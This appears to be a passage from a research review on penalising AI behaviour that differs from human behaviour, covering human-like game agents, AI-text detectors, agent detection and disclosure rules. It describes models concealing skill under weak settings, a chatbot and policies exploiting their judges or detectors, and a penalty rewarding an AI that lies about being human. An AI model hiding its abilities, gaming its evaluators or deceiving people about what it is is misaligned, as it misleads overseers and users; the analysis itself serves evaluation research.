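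### Matching players at every level

Zhang and colleagues refined the search by making the number of simulations proportional to how long Allie predicts a person would think about each position, with an average of 50. The table compares this version with others. The average error is the gap between the program's performance and its opponents' ratings, averaged over groups of opponents that each span 200 rating points.

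| Program | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players | Average error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest version | 1251 | 2138 | 146 | 51.6% |
| Allie, no search | 1134 | 2136 | 127 | 55.7% |
| Allie, equal search for every move | 1180 | 2318 | 80 | 55.9% |
| Allie, search by thinking time | 1196 | 2528 | 49 | 55.9% |

Searching in proportion to human thinking time removed the deficit against 2500-rated players. At that level, it also beat searching equally on every move by 210 points, with the same average computation.

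Accuracy rose by only 0.2 percentage points between the version without search and the best version, while performance against the strongest opponents rose by 392 points. The two versions may still differ in more than one move out of 500, since they could match people in different positions. But designers can't infer how capable an agent is from its average resemblance to people. As with the rare catastrophes in the second section, a measure that averages over ordinary decisions can miss the few that determine the outcome.

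Playing like a person also involves how long a player thinks and when they resign. Allie's predicted thinking times correlated at 0.70 with those of human players. It resigned in 86% of the positions where the human player did, and in only 0.1% of the others. Some players in the experiment still complained that Allie blundered late in the game, or thought for a long time when only one move made sense. All the players knew they were facing a program, so we can't tell from their comments whether it would have passed for a person.

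Different measures of resemblance can also give conflicting results. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) adapted Maia-2 to 16 famous champions and then added search. Accuracy in predicting the champions' moves fell from 45.5% to 26.3%, but the distance between the overall distributions of the models' and champions' moves also fell, from 0.141 to 0.101. Two sets of games by the same champion were 0.046 apart on average. Sogliuzzo et al. take this as a sign that accuracy is a poor measure of style.

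The second measure also has problems. It reduces every move to one of 225 cells on a grid, and Sogliuzzo and colleagues acknowledge that search may simply smooth the distribution. A program could also make the right kinds of moves overall but in the wrong positions. The companion chatbot in an earlier section learned to exploit a similar gap because its judge saw each reply without the conversation.

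### Players above 2500

Imitation models have little data on the very best players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) keeps a version of Maia-3 unchanged and combines it with the chess engine Stockfish. Maia-3 proposes its 16 most likely moves, Stockfish evaluates each one, and a small network uses the evaluations to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. Carlson trained this network to predict what people play, so it uses the evaluations only as far as they help predict human moves. In fast games by players rated 3000 or more, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%.

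The benefit was larger for stronger players. Carlson's main measure is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the human's move. Compared with Maia-3, Matilda reduced this by about 0.5% for players rated 2500 to 2600, by 12% for those rated 2900 to 3000, and by 22% for those above 3000. A version trained on the same elite games without engine evidence improved by only about 0.5%, so the extra data doesn't explain the improvement. The engine evidence helped most when the move Maia-3 rated most likely had a tactical flaw that the human player avoided.

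Carlson found a similar pattern in Go. Search evidence made almost no difference to predictions of amateurs but improved predictions of professionals by about 2%. The improvement was similar for games from 2014–15 and 2025. Professionals in 2014–15 had no superhuman Go programs to learn from, so they must have found these moves by their own calculation.

A more basic problem is that the chess data may include moves chosen by engines. Accounts that Lichess had labeled as bots or flagged for breaking its rules made up 12% to 42% of the samples from players rated 2800 to 2900, and 76% to 98% of those above 3000, before Carlson removed them. Such accounts were rare at ordinary levels. If any undetected engine users remain, they would make engine evidence look more useful for predicting people than it is. The Go results from 2014–15 can't have this flaw, so they are stronger evidence, although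 the effect there is much smaller. The same contamination could affect any human reference for tasks where machines already outperform people, and it is likely to be worst among the most capable examples.

### Playing with people in Diplomacy

Playing like a human can help a player win at Diplomacy, whereas in chess and Go it is useful only to someone who wants a human-like opponent. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory in Europe and choose their moves at the same time. Nobody can do well for long without cooperation, so a player has to anticipate what the others will do and behave in ways they understand. An agent that has only played against copies of itself may learn conventions that no human partner shares.

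Jacob and colleagues studied Diplomacy without negotiation, known as no-press Diplomacy. Their algorithm, piKL-Hedge, maximizes the expected score minus λ × KL(π‖h), a penalty of the same form as the one in RLHF. Each turn, it draws up to 30 likely actions for each player from a model of human play. It then simulates the turn over many rounds. In each round, every player favors actions that have scored well so far and that people often choose. The agent plays the average of its policies across all rounds.

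With λ at 0.1, the agent predicted human moves about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the imitation model. With λ at 0.001, it scored about 5% more than agents that searched without a penalty and predicted human moves about 6% better. Two earlier agents trained mainly by self-play matched only 29% and 38% of human moves.

The light penalty still helped slightly when eight different programs played in random combinations. The agent with λ at 0.001 had an average score of 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for a similar agent without the penalty and 7.9% for the imitation agent. An equal share among the seven players in a game would be 14.3%.

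These results don't show that such a light penalty would keep an agent safe. Jacob and colleagues prove that the KL divergence settles at no more than the range of possible rewards divided by λ. If rewards run from 0 to 1, this allows up to 10 nats per turn at λ = 0.1 and 1,000 nats at λ = 0.001, which is hardly a limit. The stricter constraint is that the agent considers only actions drawn from the human model. This constraint also applied to the agents without a penalty, which may be one reason the penalty made so little difference to scores.

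These results come from games between programs. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to self-play training and reports a tournament in which two agents competed with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Across 200 games, both agents had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games. They ranked first and third under an Elo-style model.

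Cicero, a Meta program that also negotiates in written messages, uses a related penalty when it plans. In 2022 it played 40 games anonymously in an online league, earned more than twice the human players' average score and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. In both cases, the agents stayed near human behavior and still beat most people. The human model kept their play understandable to others, and planning improved on people's choices.

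### Skill that weak play conceals

Human-like models can play at a beginner's level on request. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, November 2026) investigated whether a model set to play weakly has lost the ability to play well. It used Maia-2, whose rating input changes its play without changing its parameters, and collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest setting but plays the best move at higher ones.

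The researchers first tested whether setting a low rating removes knowledge from the network. For each of 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, they trained a simple classifier to tell from the network's internal activity whether the concept was present on the board. The classifiers were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating. A network set to play like a beginner therefore still represents a threat even when its move fails to address it.

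Next, they tried to recover the stronger moves. In one method, they retrained only the final layer, which turns internal activity into moves and contains 8.2% of the parameters. In the other, they amplified internal features associated with the relevant concept, without any retraining of Maia-2. The table shows how often the model then chose the best move in positions it hadn't trained on:

| Change to Maia-2 | Set below 1200 | Set to 1800–1999 |
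|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 89.4% |
| Amplifying random features | 16.3% | 89.4% |
| Amplifying relevant features | 42.7% | 90.7% |
| Retraining the final layer | 82.8% | 91.2% |

Two checks suggest that the retrained layer did not just learn to play better chess from the new examples. A layer trained on one concept was mostly worse than the original on positions that involved other concepts. And a layer trained only on the network's activity at the highest rating still raised accuracy at the lowest rating to 80.0%, so most of the information it used was already present in the network's activity at the lowest rating.

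Jiao and colleagues chose positions that Maia-2 could already solve at a higher setting, so the experiment doesn't show how much ability remains in positions that it always gets wrong. The concepts also describe the current board and leave out long plans. Jiao and colleagues don't claim that language models work the same way or that Maia-2 conceals anything deliberately. Maia-2 learned to reproduce beginners' mistakes, and keeping the knowledge but using it differently was evidently an effective way to do that.

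Even so, the result limits what anyone can conclude from human-like behavior. A tester who saw only Maia-2's moves at the lowest rating setting would judge it a beginner, and a discriminator might agree. Changing the rating input or the last layer makes the same network play far better. A human-likeness penalty can likewise restrict what an agent does while leaving it able to do much more, so evaluators who want to know what the agent could do without the penalty have to test it under other conditions.

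## What AI-text detection shows about telling machine from human

A human-likeness penalty can be no better than its detector, and researchers have tested detectors on text more than on anything else. Institutions already act on detectors' results. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) reports that the AI conference NeurIPS screened one track's submissions with the commercial detector Pangram in 2026 and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review.

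### How detectors work

Most detectors are trained classifiers. Developers train a neural network on texts by people and texts by language models to estimate the probability that a new text came from a model. This is the discriminator of the earlier sections, except that it usually stays fixed after training. The two sets of texts have to be otherwise similar, or the network learns to tell them apart by incidental differences such as length. Chatbots tend to write longer answers than people, so Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) paired human and machine answers of similar length in *Detecting the Machine*. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports that the developers of the detector Pangram train it on machine-made texts that closely match human ones.

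A likelihood test needs no training examples. It uses a language model to calculate the probability of each word in a text given the words before it. Language models tend to generate probable words, so a high average probability counts as a sign of machine writing. Binoculars refines this test by dividing how improbable the text is under one model by how improbable a second model's predictions are under the first, which partly corrects for unusual subjects.

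The ideal discriminator compares a text's probability under the human policy with its probability under the machine's. A basic likelihood test uses a scoring model to approximate the machine's probability and has no estimate of the human one. Baidya and colleagues still got good results on text from older chatbots, with an AUROC of about 0.91. (AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing.) But Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, tried two such tests on passages that 2026 models had rewritten and got 0.37 and 0.39, so the tests usually rated the human text as more machine-like. Their prompt asked for an exaggerated AI style full of abstract wording, to which the scoring models may have assigned low probability.

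### How accurate they are

A detector's accuracy depends on the share of machine texts it catches and on its false-positive rate, the share of human texts it wrongly flags. When a model has both thought up and written a text, the best detectors now do extremely well on both. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, compared detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 benchmarks. Pangram 4.1 and Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. (Two of the researchers work for Pangram and Google DeepMind.)

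Gemini had only a prompt and the text to go on, and general-purpose models have quickly become good at this kind of detection. Desai and colleagues asked models who wrote the prose and who had the ideas in a sample of 860 documents. GPT-4o, from 2024, got both right 27% of the time, while the best current models reach 91%.

The false-positive rate also depends on what counts as a flag. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), the detector GPTZero very rarely labeled a human essay "AI", but also counting "mixed" labels and low-confidence verdicts as flags raised the false-positive rate about tenfold.

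Detection is harder when a model rewords human material, and harder still when the model is newer than those the detector was trained on. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 language models, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They then trained detectors and set each one to flag 1% of human abstracts. Detectors trained on a model's own rewrites typically caught 99.9% of that model's rewrites. Detectors trained only on rewrites by the same company's earlier models caught at least 85% in 18 of 20 cases. In the other two, they caught 26.6% (GPT-5) and 3.8% (Muse-Glimmer, an open model from Meta). These two models also differed most in vocabulary from their predecessors.

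Pangram showed a similar weakness. Version 3.3.2 flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts but missed 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, compared with 6.5% of GPT-5's. A detector with a very low false-positive rate can therefore still miss most of a model's rewrites.

Detectors also perform worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. Baidya and colleagues trained classifiers on one collection of questions and answers and tested them on another that used a different chatbot and covered different subjects. The AUROC of the most robust classifier, a fine-tuned RoBERTa language model, fell from 0.9998 to 0.966. The AUROC of a classifier that used hand-picked statistics fell from 0.96 to 0.63. A third classifier gave the human answers in the new collection an average probability of 85% of being machine-made. Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic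 Analysis*, looked for the cause in 80 linguistic features, such as verb tense and pronoun use. Many features correlated with the drops in particular cases, but no feature explained all the drops.

### People as detectors

Ordinary readers do little better than chance at telling AI text from human text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether self-descriptions were written by AI and were right 50% to 52% of the time. It also cites a study in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. Frequent use of AI for one's own writing helps far more. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), five such users judged 300 articles, and their majority vote misclassified only one. The researchers chose these five partly because they did well, so not every frequent user will be this accurate.

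Turing tests use conversation instead of finished text, and the judges are usually unpracticed. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. They guessed correctly 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when their partner was a model. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finland, where the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. Of the judges' final verdicts in 36 games, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

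Speech is harder to fake than text. Human judges in *Human or Machine?* (2026) classified spoken dialogues correctly 73% of the time, while nine AI models averaged 45%. AI judges do better on written dialogue. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 identified which of two conversations was between two people 78% of the time.

Passing a Turing test is weak evidence that a model's behavior is close to a human's in the sense the penalty requires, because a practiced reader or a trained classifier may easily identify a model that fools a casual judge for two minutes.

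### Base models read as human

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, discovered that commercial detectors don't respond to machine writing as such. They compared base models, trained only to predict text, with instruction-tuned versions of the same models. They took 256 human and 256 AI-generated passages, including news stories, abstracts and encyclopedia entries, and kept only the first sentence of each. Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, in both versions, then continued from those sentences, and GPTZero and Pangram scored only the continuations. The table gives the average probability of human authorship that the detectors assigned when Llama continued a human sentence:

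| Version of Llama-3-8B | GPTZero | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Instruction-tuned | 30.3% | 17.1% |

Qwen showed a similar gap, and so did both models when they continued AI-written sentences. The detectors rated the base model's continuations of these sentences as almost certainly human-written, even though the text was entirely machine-written.

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, found the same pattern with more models and with continuations of matched length. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' texts and 9.2% of the base models'. The tuned and base models received differently formatted prompts, which explains part of the gap. When three pairs of models received the same plain prompt, the tuned version's detection rate was still 31 to 90 percentage points higher.

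Detectors may be picking up the effects of the training that follows pretraining, which would be encouraging for a human-likeness penalty. A base model has only learned to predict, while later training pushes it toward a reward. If a detector's score rises with that push, it roughly measures the optimization that the penalty is supposed to restrain. In a control experiment consistent with this interpretation, Xu and colleagues trained the tuned models further on ordinary web text, and the continuations regained much of their human-likeness.

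The less hopeful reading is that detectors register only a writing style that current training methods happen to produce. Anand and colleagues found that, in many models, one component of the internal activity carries much of the detectable difference. When they suppressed it, Pangram's detection rate fell by 73 to 98 percentage points in seven of 11 models. An AI judge still found the altered models' text more relevant than the base models' in 95% of comparisons, so most of the usefulness that later training had added survived without the mark. (Two of the five models in that comparison had barely become less detectable, so the figure somewhat overstates the case.)

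The mark also varies by company. Desai and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Optimization in general would be unlikely to leave three such different marks. Models also usually mistook text by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude's. Desai and colleagues suggest that this may come from training on another model's output. If so, a model can acquire the mark by imitation, without the optimization that the mark is supposed to be evidence of.

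A detector can respond to a text's ideas as well as its style. When people wrote stories in their own words from an AI model's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the ideas as machine-made in 98% of cases. Other leading models did so in 30% to 80% of cases, so this ability is recent and uneven.

Commercial detectors may also have labeled base-model text as human simply because they saw little of it in training. Nakajima and Mizuno's classifiers detected almost all text from models whose output they had been trained on, so a classifier trained on base-model text might detect that too.

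The style reading has better support so far, but nobody has run the decisive experiment, which would be to train one base model for longer and longer on a reward unrelated to writing style and check whether detection rates rise. Anand and colleagues compared only finished models, so they couldn't separate the effects of example answers, raters' preferences and safety training.

### Training against a detector

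Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026), in *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, trained a small instruction-tuned Llama model using a fixed detector's score as the reward. The detector scored 99% on existing text, on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. Before training, the detector classified one of the model's 66 test texts as human. After training, it classified 39 as human, or 65 if the system could choose among up to ten attempts at each text.

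The model fooled the detector largely by writing more simply. The average text shrank from 551 words to 374, the vocabulary narrowed, and the rate of repeated word pairs rose from 14% to 22%. Tommasel and Rodriguez conclude that this didn't make the writing more human-like. Their two entries came sixth and seventh in a competition judged by detectors the model had never trained against, so only part of the advantage carried over.

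Tommasel and Rodriguez also used a KL penalty to keep the model close to the original. Without it, full training degenerated into repeated words. A light penalty prevented this, but a heavy one stopped the model from learning to fool the detector. The detector classified the original model's text as machine-made almost every time, so the two measures of human-likeness, closeness to the original model and fooling the detector, conflicted.

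As with the hacked judge in *Echo-N1*, the detector's accuracy on existing text was a poor guide to the text an optimizer would find.

Wang and colleagues checked whether numbers, names and quoted phrases survived when 11 commercial tools rewrote AI text to read as human. Each tool changed or dropped at least one of these in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Many of the quoted phrases were only sample wording, so changing them didn't necessarily make the text false. But even with quotations left out, 10 of the 11 tools altered a number or name in at least a fifth of the documents. The study had only 20 relevant documents per tool, and AI systems, not people, validated the checking program.

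The tools that were best at evading detection were expected to be the least accurate. The correlation was in that direction but too uncertain to confirm this, and the two tools that were worst at evading detection still altered about half of their documents. A detector's result is therefore a poor guide to whether a text is accurate.

### Whether retraining helps

Retraining a detector on the policy's latest output, as GAIL does, corrects the errors the policy has learned to exploit. If the detector keeps up, the policy can keep scoring well only by resembling people. In *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026), a detector trained alongside an attacker reached 99.5% accuracy from a few dozen examples, compared with 86.1% for an ordinary RoBERTa classifier. This shows that the detector improved, but not that the attacker's writing became more human.

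Retraining a detector can also make it miss text it used to catch. Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors for OpenAI's three latest models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. If designers retrain only on a policy's newest behavior, the policy may be able to return to earlier behavior that the detector no longer catches. They can guard against this by keeping earlier examples, but that can lead to other errors. A single detector trained on all 23 models wrongly flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Running 23 separate detectors and counting a text as machine-written if any of them flagged it caught at least 98.6% of every model's rewrites, but it also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. In a training signal, such false alarms would penalize an agent for behaving like a person.

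A fixed detector is best used only to measure systems that have never trained against it. A detector used as a reward needs continual retraining on both old and new behavior, and even then its score reflects only the differences it has learned to detect.

### Detectability and danger

Even a perfect detector would only establish whether a person or a machine wrote a text, not whether the text is harmful. People write fraudulent letters and propaganda, so a detector has little to find when a machine writes them the way people do. In Wang and colleagues' audit, the tool whose output looked most human, with an average human probability of 96%, altered a number, name or quotation in 13 of 20 documents. Detectors also flag harmless news stories and essays because an instruction-tuned model wrote them.

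The penalty can do little to prevent persuasion and deceit, because people constantly do both. In writing, it should work best against failures that look strange, such as when one model refused to write an essay and then praised its own refusal.

Designers could use one trustworthy writer as the reference instead of humans in general, and detectors are becoming good enough to support this. Desai and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous conference reviews without a list of candidates. This works mainly for people who have published a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 identified fewer than 2% of the texts by people it reported not knowing at all. A classifier trained on one person's private writing could work for those who have published little, but it would still measure how closely a text resembles that person's writing, not whether it is true.

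### Telling agents from people by their actions

AI agents now browse websites, fill in forms and shop, and their clicks and keystrokes can reveal that they aren't human. For *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a browser. Detectors with only two categories, human and scripted bot, often classified the agent as human. The two worst did so in 39.1% and 34.5% of sessions. When the researchers added a third category for AI agents, the detectors identified the agent in every session, even when it replayed recorded human mouse movements.

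The detectors were picking up the software that connects the agent to the browser. This software can click a button without producing the small movements of a physical mouse, and Choudhary and colleagues say the signal isn't evidence of how the agent reasons. The human recordings also came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to screen out bots, while the agent did other tasks, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. Most of the six agents in *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) relied on the keyboard more than the mouse, but one, Skyvern, behaved more like a person.

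Some of the signal does come from the model. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers to tell which of 14 models was browsing Wikipedia and Amazon through the same software. For most models, the F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, was above 70%, and the best reached 96%, compared with about 7% for guessing. Timing was the most useful clue. Random delays weakened the classifiers, but retraining them on delayed sessions largely restored their accuracy, because they learned to rely on the actions instead. Accuracy fell almost to chance on different browsing software, and recovered to 74–81% only after the classifiers were trained on sessions from both programs.

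A penalty built on such detectors would mostly train an agent to move the mouse like a person. The agent could satisfy the penalty and still buy the wrong thing or delete the wrong file. Christiano's suggestion from the first section, that the human should operate the AI by remote control, would remove many of these accidental differences because both would act through the same software. The discriminator would then have to rely on differences in which pages they visit and what they do there, which matter more for safety. None of these studies tested whether harmful sessions are easier to detect than harmless ones.

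### Passing as human and disclosing what it is

A system trained to be hard to tell from a person also becomes better at deceiving people about what it is. The penalty can reward lying. If someone asks "Are you human?", nearly every person answers yes, so an agent that truthfully answers no is easier to tell from a person and can be penalized for it.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the opposite of indistinguishability. Under Article 50, providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a machine-readable form. Under the Act's original timetable, these duties apply from August 2, 2026. Exceptions include tools that only assist with standard editing.

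One reply is that an AI can be labeled without changing how it behaves. A chat service can show a notice above the conversation, however human the replies sound. For agents that browse the web, Choudhary and colleagues mention a protocol from the internet company Cloudflare that lets an agent identify itself to websites with a cryptographic signature. The website's operator can then tell that the visitor is an AI agent, even if it acts as a careful person would.

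For this to work, designers have to hide the label from the discriminator during training, or the label alone would reveal the agent every time. They also have to exempt the agent's answers to questions about its identity from the penalty and train it to answer truthfully. Christiano's block-stacking robot needed a similar exemption for its slow timing, but the exemption for identity questions is easier to define.

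The label protects people only while it stays attached. Someone can copy a chatbot's reply into an email without the notice, or run an open model with no label. Recipients and users then have to detect the machine from its behavior, which the penalty makes harder.
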